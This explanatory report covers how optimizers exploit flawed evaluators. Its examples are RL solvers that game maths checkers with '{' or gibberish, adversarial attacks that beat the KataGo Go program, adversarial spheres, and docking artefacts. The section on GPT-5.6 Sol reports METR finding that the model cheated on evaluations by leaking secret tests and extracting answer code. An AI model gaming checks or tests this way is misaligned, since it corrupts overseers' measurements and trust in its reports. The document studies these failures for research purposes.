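Resampling whole answers is very slow when correct ones are rare. If an answer has 30 steps with two equally likely choices at each, and only one sequence is right, the solver needs about a billion attempts on average. If an evaluator could score unfinished answers perfectly, the solver could discard each wrong step at once and finish after sampling about 60 steps on average.

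*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors in such an evaluator can accumulate. In one example, the solver writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and the goal is to produce all strings without a c equally often. The evaluator overrates every unfinished string that ends in a. If it does so by 10 percent, the solver picks a about 52 percent of the time instead of 50. The difference is hard to notice in a string of 10 letters, but over 1,000 letters the average number of a's rises by 1.5 standard deviations. Every string still avoids c, so the harm here is a loss of variety.

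In another, more damaging example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the evaluator's scores are one step late, so they reflect every choice except the latest one. Each score is within a factor of two of the right value, but all the options the solver is choosing between get the same score, so it writes what it would have written with no evaluator. Rohatgi and colleagues use an algorithm that sometimes deletes its latest steps, because a late score can still show that an earlier choice was bad. They prove that with this algorithm, the harm from a broad class of evaluator errors no longer grows with the length of the answer.

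### Using a checker to train the solver

Developers also use a checker's verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning. At the exact optimum described in the previous section, an answer's probability depends only on its score and its probability before training. Two accepted answers have the same score, so they keep the same relative odds as before training. Ideal training would therefore do exactly as well on each question as unlimited resampling.

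Real training adjusts the solver on all questions at once. A correct answer to one question is usually wrong for the next, but a trick that the checker accepts on every question earns a reward every time. As the solver learns the trick, the checker accepts a larger share of its wrong answers, so b rises during training, although the accepted-answer formula treats it as fixed.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of several checkers on fixed data with their behaviour as training rewards. For the fixed data, GPT-4o labelled 8,000 answers to maths problems as matching or not matching the known solution. Two people who labelled 1,000 examples agreed closely with GPT-4o.

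Checkers that follow hand-written rules accepted almost no wrong answers, but they rejected 14 percent of correct ones on average, such as 45° when the known solution was π/4. They rejected more correct answers when the solver was stronger and the problems more varied. On general science questions, one checker accepted only 47 percent of correct answers.

A language model can recover many of the correct answers that the rules reject by re-examining the rejected answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tried a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both as released and after fine-tuning on about 20,000 examples of checking. They also tried xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter solver with each combination of rules and model. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers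 that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. AIME24 is a set of competition problems on which the solver scored 0.3 percent before training.

| Model that re-examines rejected answers | Precision on fixed data | Recall on fixed data | Solver's AIME24 score after training | Did the solver exploit the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 93.5% | 15.3% | No |
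| 1.5B model as released | 98.6% | 96.8% | 20.4% | No |
| 1.5B model after fine-tuning | 98.3% | 97.3% | 17.8% | Yes |
| xVerify | 99.2% | 97.7% | 21.7% | No |

On the fixed data, the checker that uses the original 1.5B model and the one that uses the fine-tuned version score within half a percentage point of each other. In training, the fine-tuned one failed after about 450 steps. The rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell, because the solver had started answering with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. On general science questions, the solver trained with this checker scored 35.9 percent on a separate test, slightly below its 36.4 percent before training. Training with the rules alone raised the score to 41.4 percent.

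Hardly any solver would answer a maths problem with "{" before training, so ordinary answers provide almost no evidence of how a checker treats it. To test such cases directly, Huang, Zeng and colleagues gave the checking models 13 kinds of nonsense answer to 471 problems. The fine-tuned model accepted meaningless symbols 29.5 percent of the time. The released version accepted them 23.6 percent of the time, even though training had never exploited this flaw. The researchers suggest that the solver was too weak to find it. Chance may also have played a part, since a solver has to happen on a trick before training can reinforce it. A training run without exploitation is therefore only modest evidence that the checker is sound.

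xVerify accepted these symbols 0.2 percent of the time, and during training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang, Zeng and colleagues think this is partly because it writes no reasoning that a misleading answer could steer. Size helped less consistently. Across all the nonsense answers, a general model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2 percent on average, while a version of the same size specialized in maths accepted 12 percent. All of these comparisons rely on GPT-4o, whose agreement with people was itself measured on ordinary answers, so shared mistakes would go unnoticed, as in the gold-model experiment.

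Going back to fixed rules would avoid these tricks, and a developer would lose little by doing so for simple numerical answers. But *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also compared rules with checking models as training rewards, and found that a strong checking model becomes highly important when the answers are harder to verify.

### Training against deliberately flawed checkers

Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which a program can compute the true value exactly, so they didn't need a judge like GPT-4o. The task is to explain decisions made under access rules, which allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The solver states the decision and cites the features responsible for it. Only 124,416 combinations of features exist, so a program can work out which features determine each decision. An explanation has a high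 true value if it cites those features and no others.

They trained a solver with 4 billion parameters against this exact score and against several flawed versions of it. One flawed checker rewards any set of features sufficient to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so a solver can get a full score by citing nearly every feature. Another checks that the relevant features are present but ignores extra ones.

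Before training, they measured each checker's selection error. Like Sriraman and Block's pairwise error, this is the chance of ranking two answers wrongly. The true score before training was 0.73. Where a cell has two values, they come from separate runs.

| Checker used as reward | Selection error | True score after training | Checker's own score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 | 0.93, 0.89 |
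| Access rules with one rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.88, 0.84 | 0.62, 0.46 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.52, 0.35 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Ignores extra features | 0.13 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Rewards any sufficient set | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

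The checker with a missing rule gave scores that were far too low but ranked explanations almost correctly, and it trained the solver about as well as the exact score did. The checker that rewards any sufficient set ranked more pairs wrongly, and the solver learned to exploit it. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6 out of ten. The solver nearly always got the decision right, so checking only the decision gave its explanations the same reward, and the solver learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

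Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic checkers, which overrate explanations on average, do more damage than pessimistic ones with the same selection error. This conclusion depends on adjusting for the share of training steps in which the rewards differed enough for the solver to learn from them. Without the adjustment, a checker that misread 15 percent of features did at least as much damage as one that ignored extra features, although their selection errors were nearly equal.

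The difference is clearer in the checkers' scores, which a developer would see. With random misreadings, the score was low, so the run looked like a failure. The two checkers that reward extra features gave scores close to 1 even as the explanations got worse.

A checker's optimism does harm only if it concerns something the solver can learn to do. In a repeat of the experiment with Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, training against the checker that rewards any sufficient set lowered the true score by only 0.017 compared with training on the exact score, which is within the margin of error. After better preparatory training, the drop was 0.087. This fits Huang, Zeng and colleagues' suggestion that their solver was too weak to exploit the released 1.5B model. A checker that has worked with one solver may therefore fail with a more capable one.

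The direction of the harm is better established than its size. In ten repetitions with other software and settings, this checker always led to a lower true score than the exact checker, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and none of the explanations the researchers tested explains why it was smaller.

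Arunkumar and colleagues' measurement before training predicted which checkers the solver would exploit, but Huang, Zeng and colleagues' fixed data did not. The choice of examples probably explains the difference, since Arunkumar and colleagues wrote their own test explanations and deliberately included some that cited too many features. A similar test of the maths checkers would have worked only if someone had thought to submit "{". Knowing the overall error rate does not replace such a test. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Arunkumar and colleagues cite, systematic checking errors on arithmetic problems had effects ranging from slower learning to complete collapse, and the error rate did not predict which.

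Only one run used a language-model judge, and the judge did no measurable harm. Its selection error was 0.09, and the solver reached a true score of 0.87, about the same as in the runs that used the exact score.

### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

False positives also distort tests of what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit research organization, summarizes a model's ability at software work by its 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The tests contain more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

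METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

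| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting the cheating attempts as successes accepts every false positive that METR found. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly, which is unknown because it cheated. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Even the lowest estimate would be too high if the model also cheated in ways that METR didn't detect.

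METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

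METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because more dangerous behaviour would probably have been visible too. It would be more worried by a future model that showed much less cheating. A method for detecting cheating is itself an evaluator, and a developer who keeps changing a model until the detector finds nothing may end up with a model that cheats in ways the detector misses. METR says a conventional test before release can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

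## Rare errors that a search can reach: a two-sphere classifier and Go programs

Ordinary tests would almost never have included the "{" that fooled a maths checker during training. Random tests measure how often an evaluator makes errors, but whether a search finds those errors also depends on how much it must change an ordinary input to reach one. Errors can be too rare to appear in millions of random tests and still be only a small change away from almost every ordinary input.

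### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as "Adversarial Spheres", demonstrated this on an artificial task. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space, given as a list of 500 coordinates. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, spread evenly over each surface. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on. A perfect rule is to square the 500 coordinates, add them up, and answer "outer" if the total is above a threshold between 1 and 1.69.

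Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. They tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors, so with 95 percent confidence its error rate was below about 1 in 6.7 million.

Next they searched for errors:

1. Start at a random point on one of the spheres.
2. Take a small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss, which measures how badly it classifies the point.
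3. Rescale the coordinates so that the point is back on its sphere.
4. Repeat until the network misclassifies the point, for up to 1,000 steps.

The third step ensures that any error the search finds is a point the random test could have drawn. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random starting point to the nearest error found was 0.18, whereas two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart. The closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The researchers also found a circle on the outer sphere where the network misclassified every point.

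Finding an error by drawing random points would take at least 6.7 million draws on average. A search that returns only errors has a KL divergence of at least 15.7 from the base distribution. This search takes at most 1,000 steps, but it needs access to the network's internals to compute the best direction for each step.

### How an accurate classifier can be wrong almost everywhere

A simpler classifier shows where such errors come from. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a "quadratic network", which rotates the input to get new coordinates z₁ to z₅₀₀ and answers "outer" if

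α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1.

It makes no errors on either sphere if, and only if, every coefficient α lies between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data, the network learned 500 correct coefficients. With a million training points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range, but the network still made no errors on 20 million random points. Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at about 1 in 10²⁰. (A figure in the paper shows 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of 1 in 10¹¹.)

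For example, suppose that 250 of the coefficients are 0.4 and the other 250 are 1.2, so that all of them are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates. The sum is then close to 0.8, the average coefficient, and the network correctly classifies the point as inner. The sum's standard deviation is only 0.025, so an error requires a sum about eight standard deviations above average, which happens roughly once in 10¹⁷ random points.

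A search can reach an error by making the 250 coordinates with the coefficient 1.2 about 22 percent larger and the others about 29 percent smaller. This changes a typical coordinate by about 0.01 and moves the point by only 0.26. In a random point, hundreds of small deviations mostly cancel, but a search can make them all shift the sum in the same direction.

Training can introduce such errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network with 500 correct coefficients and then trained it, the average loss fell but the worst loss rose quickly. After 1,000 training steps, a search could find errors again. Training minimized the average loss on ordinary points, which can fall even as some coefficients leave the permitted range.

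### The theorem

The paper's theorem connects the frequency of errors with their distance. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, with μ at most one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

z(μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and z(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. The table gives this limit for two values of n.

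| Share of the sphere misclassified | Limit on average distance, 500 dimensions | Limit on average distance, 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.06 | 0.013 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.037 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.048 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 | 0.060 |

In 500 dimensions, the limit doubles only if errors become 10,000 times rarer, going from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. The limit holds for any classifier because the proof uses only the size of the set of errors.

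The proof starts from an older result that errors are as far as possible from other points when they form a single cap, like the region around one pole of a globe. On an ordinary globe, a cap that covers 1 percent of the surface begins at a latitude of 78.5 degrees, so most places are far from it. In 500 dimensions, such a cap begins at only 6 degrees.

This is because the squares of a point's 500 coordinates must add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically around 1/√500, or 0.045, including the one that measures height above the equator. About 95 percent of the sphere's surface lies within 5 degrees of the equator, and a cap must extend almost to that band to cover even 1 percent of the surface. This is true whichever direction is north, so nearly every point is close to the cap. If the errors are spread over several patches instead, points are typically even closer to an error.

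Gilmer and colleagues checked the theorem on 60 networks, covering three designs and five amounts of training data. Whenever a network made enough errors to measure their frequency, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theorem's limit. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters behaved much like the quadratic network. So on this task, the only way to move errors much further away is to make them much rarer.

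The theorem allows a classifier to have no errors. The quadratic network with 500 correct coefficients has none, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that makes almost no errors on the two spheres, even under search. In fewer than 100 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues found no errors in the trained ordinary network, although their search may have missed some.

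### Why natural images are different

Adversarial examples motivated this work. They are images that a classifier mislabels after a change so small that people hardly notice it. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) similarly proves that almost every point on a high-dimensional sphere is close to any set that is not too small. But natural images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues showed that this difference matters.

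They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. These images vary a lot in about 100 directions and very little in the rest. A region at the far end of the direction with the most variation can contain 1 percent of the images and still be far from most of the others. The table compares the errors of two networks with such a region, which is not the error set of any real classifier.

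| Set of errors | Share of ordinary digits | Average distance from a digit |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical region | 1% | 6.59 |
| Standard network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Network trained on errors found by search | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The network trained to resist search makes twice as many errors on ordinary digits as the standard network, but its nearest errors are almost four times as far away. The estimated distance of 5.0 is probably somewhat too high, because a search can miss the nearest error. Anyone who compared the networks only on random digits would choose the one that is easier to attack.

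Geometry therefore doesn't force the errors of image classifiers to be as close to ordinary images as they are. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) offers a different explanation, in which real data may occupy a thin, low-dimensional surface in a much larger space, and a classifier can be right on the surface but wrong just off it. Ordinary inputs would then never include these errors, so no number of random tests could measure how common they are. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

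### Attacking a Go program

Go programs are a more practical test because the search for errors must use legal moves in a real game. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying all of them.

KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human, uses a neural network with two main outputs. The policy output suggests moves, and the value output estimates the probability of winning from a given position. Before each move, KataGo follows many possible continuations, scores the resulting positions with the value output, and averages the scores for each candidate move. Each position it examines counts as one "visit", so the number of visits measures the amount of search.

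KataGo's value output is an evaluator, and its search is an optimizer that favours moves leading to highly scored positions. If the value output overrates some kind of position, the search will favour moves that lead to it. KataGo learned from games against itself, so its base distribution is the positions that occur in those games.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a much smaller network, the "adversary", to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the "victim". The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. During its search it could query the victim's network to predict the victim's replies, but it could not read the victim's weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version, or one with more search, each time it won often enough. Training rewarded it for beating this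 one opponent, whether or not it played good Go.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent, but it won only about 1 percent of these games. Training this adversary took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack stopped working when KataGo searched with 32 or more visits per move.

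The researchers then barred the victim from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the first adversary lost every game. They trained a second adversary against this version, and it learned a completely different method. Its training took about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's and about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. The table shows its results against KataGo without the ban on passing.

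| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with a little over 128 visits. The adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server and ranked at about the level of a novice.

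### The loop that KataGo misjudges

The second adversary starts by placing a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a chain of stones that forms a loop. Over the next hundred or so moves, the adversary surrounds the loop from the outside. KataGo could save its stones with moves that a human player would easily find, but it plays elsewhere because its value output rates the loop as safe. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the loop.

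David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information along a group of stones. If the group forms a loop, this information would come round again, and the network would count the same liberties several times. Nobody has confirmed this mechanism, but the loop clearly affects KataGo's estimates. In one real position, changing the colour of one stone broke the loop without endangering or saving any stones, and the estimates of many versions of KataGo changed dramatically.

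Such loops are very rare in normal games. Players had used KataGo as a training partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang, Gleave and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. But even in the ten games they examined that the adversary lost, it had created a loop, or a loop with one stone missing. An adversary can thus make a very rare position occur in nearly every game.

One team member, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program, the strongest available on a public server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent. He used the same method to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

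Other people have since beaten several more Go programs in this way. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Averaging the value estimates of several such programs would probably not remove the error, because the programs share it.

### What more search achieved

More search helped KataGo. The win rates above fell from 100 percent with no search to 72 percent with 10 million visits, but that much search takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

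Wang, Gleave and colleagues also examined ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. KataGo chose a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000. Once the search reaches the capture, it no longer has to rely on the value output's estimate of the loop. Until then, additional visits mostly produce more estimates with the same mistake.

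As the adversary trained against victims that searched more, it learned to set traps that took longer to close. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 to 8.4. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits for each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

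The early passing trick and the loop therefore differ in how far ahead a search must look to find the damage. After a pass, a very short search reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the real score, but it doesn't reach the loop's capture of a large group many moves later.

### What training on the found positions achieved

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from positions with loops. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 400 games against the new version playing with search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained KataGo, after which the adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. It still used a loop, but in a different part of the board. Its win rate against the old version of KataGo fell from 97 to 56 percent, so each attack was partly specific to its target.

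*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's, which he had continued and extended with more positions. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

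| Victim | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits | Adversary's training computation as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Not reported | 78% | 467% |

These win rates are lower bounds on how often each program can be beaten, because a longer or better attack might win more often. The two KataGo figures came from different adversaries, so they don't show that KataGo became easier to beat between December and May.

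All four of these adversaries used loops. The loops look much alike to a human, and an amateur can nearly always escape by capturing the stones inside. But the retrained networks evidently did not generalize to loops of a different size or with different stones inside. In the nine-round experiment, each new KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95 percent of games, but this training protected it poorly against the next adversary. The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, and the original version won 66 percent of its games against the final one.

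Retraining also left other kinds of errors. One new adversary, which did not use a loop, beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating a position then prevented KataGo from recapturing. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The vision transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 percent of its games against this one at 512 visits. However, the researchers had trained the transformer for a relatively short time, which is why attacking it took more compute than training it, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

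Tseng and colleagues consider training by self-play a likely remaining cause. This is plausible because a program that wrongly rates loops as safe has no reason to attack one, so the copy it plays against never learns to defend them. Self-play also searches for weaknesses, but the attacker makes the same misjudgment as its target.

The same sequence has occurred outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a neural network that interprets error signals in a quantum computer. Retraining it on attacks reduced the original attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 percent but also lowered accuracy on ordinary data from about 96 to 94.5 percent. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point.

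Retraining did increase the computation needed to attack KataGo. The adversary that won 94 percent of its games against the original program with the ban on passing needed about 1,200 days of computation on one graphics processor. The adversary that won 75 percent against the May 2024 version used about 3,700. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, so they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. But in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

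## Screening billions of molecules with a scoring formula

The adversaries that beat KataGo trained to do so. An optimizer can also select an evaluator's mistakes without training or an opponent, by sorting a long enough list. Chemists looking for new drugs sort molecules using molecular docking, which estimates by computer how tightly each molecule in a library would bind to a chosen protein.

A docking program takes the three-dimensional structure of a protein and tries to fit each molecule into a pocket in the protein, in many positions and shapes. For each fit, a scoring formula adds up the estimated energies of attraction and subtracts penalties such as the energy needed to strip water from the molecule. The program keeps the score of the best fit. Chemists then buy or make some of the high-ranking molecules and test them in the laboratory. The formula is the evaluator, a molecule's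 actual binding strength is its true value, and the ranking is the optimizer.

The formula has to be crude because each molecule gets so little computing time. One screen of 1.3 billion molecules took 740,000 hours of processor time, or about two seconds per molecule. The guide *Ten quick tips to perform meaningful and reproducible molecular docking calculations* warns that docking scores often omit the entropic part of binding, which includes the cost of holding a flexible molecule in place.

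### How the top of the list changes

Suppliers now offer molecules that nobody has made yet but that they can readily make to order. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, report that the number of available molecules has grown since 2016 from 3.5 million to over 29 billion. To see how this growth affects docking, they screened between 344 million and about 1.7 billion molecules against three proteins, the dopamine D4, sigma-2 and serotonin 5-HT2A receptors. They then drew random subsets of each library, from 100,000 molecules upwards, and compared the 5,000 best scores at each size.

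These scores kept improving by roughly the same amount with every tenfold increase in library size. Part of the improvement was probably real. Earlier laboratory tests of about 500 molecules against each of the D4 and sigma-2 receptors had shown that the chance of binding rises as the score improves, until it reaches a plateau. Larger libraries contained more molecules with scores on that plateau, and a wider variety of them.

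If the tail of the scores falls exponentially, the top scores should improve by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in library size. In the largest libraries, the single best score rose faster than this, as it would with a heavier tail. Lyu and colleagues inspected the very highest-scoring molecules and found artefacts, which score well only because of a gap or approximation in the formula. For the D4 receptor, these were mostly molecules bent into strained shapes. For the sigma-2 receptor, the formula underestimated the energy needed to remove water from some molecules, and others had the wrong electric charges or a hydrogen atom in the wrong place.

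Misplaced hydrogen atoms affected over 98 of the top 100 molecules in the sigma-2 screen. Artefacts were almost absent below the top 100,000 molecules, which made up less than 0.01 percent of the library.

Lyu and colleagues explain the crowding with an example. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact, and the chemists can test 100 molecules however large the library is. A library of a million contains 10 artefacts, so they make up at most a tenth of the top 100. A library of a billion contains 10,000, which could fill the entire top 100. For the smaller library, the density ratio is 10,000, and the first limit at the start of the report also gives a tenth.

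Before a large screen, chemists normally check a docking setup by testing whether it ranks known binders above decoys, which are similar molecules that probably don't bind. One such check for the 5-HT2A receptor used 47 known binders and 2,050 decoys. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact, there is about a 2 percent chance that the decoys include any. Stein, Yang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Property-Unmatched Decoys in Docking Benchmarks* that tuning a setup only to do well on this kind of test can create false confidence in the later screen. Chemists can correct the formula for a known artefact, but a different one may appear with the next protein.

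Most of docking's mistakes are smaller. The formula slightly overrates many ordinary molecules, and the optimizer's curse makes overrated molecules more common among high scorers. Lyu and colleagues distinguish these errors from artefacts because the errors are spread much more evenly through the ranking, so remedies for artefacts won't remove them.

### Laboratory hit rates

Two projects have compared the hit rate, which is the share of tested molecules that turn out to be active, between a smaller and a larger library. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) covers AmpC β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme and antibacterial target. The blogger medchemash gives the detailed counts in *Virtual screening. Validated*. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* (Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues, 2026) covers CB2, a receptor involved in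 inflammation and pain. The last column gives the weakest binding that counted as a hit, expressed as a concentration, where lower means tighter binding.

| Protein | Molecules in library | Tested | Active | Hit rate | Weakest binding counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmpC | 99 million | 44 | 5 | 11.4% | 400 μM |
| AmpC | 1.7 billion | 1,296 | 290 | 22.4% | 400 μM |
| CB2 | 7 million | 34 | 6 | 17.6% | 15 μM |
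| CB2 | 2.6 billion | 290 | 49 | 16.9% | 15 μM |

For AmpC, the hit rate doubled from 11.4 percent in the smaller screen to 22.4 percent in the larger one. The doubling alone is only moderate evidence of an improvement, because if the true rate in the smaller screen had also been 22.4 percent, a random 44 molecules would still have given anything from about 10 to 35 percent. In samples drawn from the larger set, the measured hit rate became stable only with several hundred molecules, which confirmed that small tests are unreliable. The evidence is stronger for the best candidates. For a selection of 44 from the larger screen, medchemash gives a hit rate of 47.7 percent, too far above 11.4 percent to be a likely result of chance, although the selection methods differed slightly between the two screens. The larger screen also found 58 times as many inhibitors, mostly because the chemists tested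 29 times as many molecules.

For CB2, Rachman and colleagues write in their abstract that the hit rate improved, but the improvement they report is among the molecules with the best scores, and the overall rates are practically equal. They describe the smaller test as underpowered, and its six hits out of 34 are compatible with a true rate between about 8 and 34 percent. The two screens also used different structures of the receptor, one in its active state and one in its inactive state. A third screen docked 1.6 billion molecules against the active structure used in the smaller screen, but Rachman and colleagues fully measured only 22 of its 49 promising molecules, so its hit rate could be anywhere from 11 to 28 percent.

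The gain in potency is clearer. The best binder from the large CB2 library bound at least 14 times as tightly as the best from the small one. Binding also improved in the AmpC comparison. *The impact of compound library size on the performance of scoring functions* reports that a different docking program also found more potent molecules in a larger library for six other proteins. These additional results matter because the AmpC and CB2 results both come from the laboratories of Shoichet and Irwin, who have co-founded companies that work on docking or drug discovery.

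Larger libraries therefore gave better molecules, and in neither comparison did artefacts measurably lower the hit rate. However, the chemists filtered the top-scoring molecules before testing any. In the large CB2 screen, they removed strained molecules and those with poorly matched hydrogen bonds, grouped the rest by similarity, and examined 4,839 groups by eye before choosing 327 molecules to order. The hit rates therefore measure docking combined with these filters, and choosing by score alone could have produced much lower ones.

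Searching a given library more thoroughly can also lower the hit rate. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* describes a program that uses chemical similarity to choose which molecules to dock. The program found half of the high scorers in a library of 13.2 billion molecules by docking only 0.03 percent of them. Laboratory hit rates were substantially higher when the search stopped early. The paper suggests that the search finds large families of similar molecules first and that these are more promising. A high scorer with few similar molecules may more often be a false positive.

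### Testing below the very top

Artefacts crowd the highest ranks, so chemists can avoid many of them by testing molecules ranked slightly lower. Lyu and colleagues propose dividing the top million molecules into five ranges (1–100, 101–1,000, 1,001–10,000, 10,001–100,000 and 100,001–1,000,000) and testing 20 molecules from each. The table applies these ranges to their example of one artefact in 100,000, assuming that every artefact scores better than every molecule that isn't one.

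| Molecules docked | Artefacts in the library | Artefacts among the top 100 | Artefacts among 100 from five ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 million | 100 | 100% | 20% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 100% | 40% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100% | 60% |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 100% | 80% |

In simulations by Lyu and colleagues, some ordinary molecules outscore artefacts. For large libraries, selecting molecules from across the ranks reduced the share of artefacts among the selected molecules from 100 percent to between 25 and 50 percent. Like a quantilizer, this rule does not select only the highest-scoring candidates.

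Testing lower-ranked molecules avoids artefacts but can miss good candidates, depending on the protein. For the D4 and sigma-2 receptors, hundreds of thousands of molecules may score on the plateau where the chance of binding is about the same, so moving down the list loses little. For AmpC, hit rates and binding strength kept improving with the score, so a chemist who moved down the list would lose some of the best candidates.

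### Rescoring with a second method

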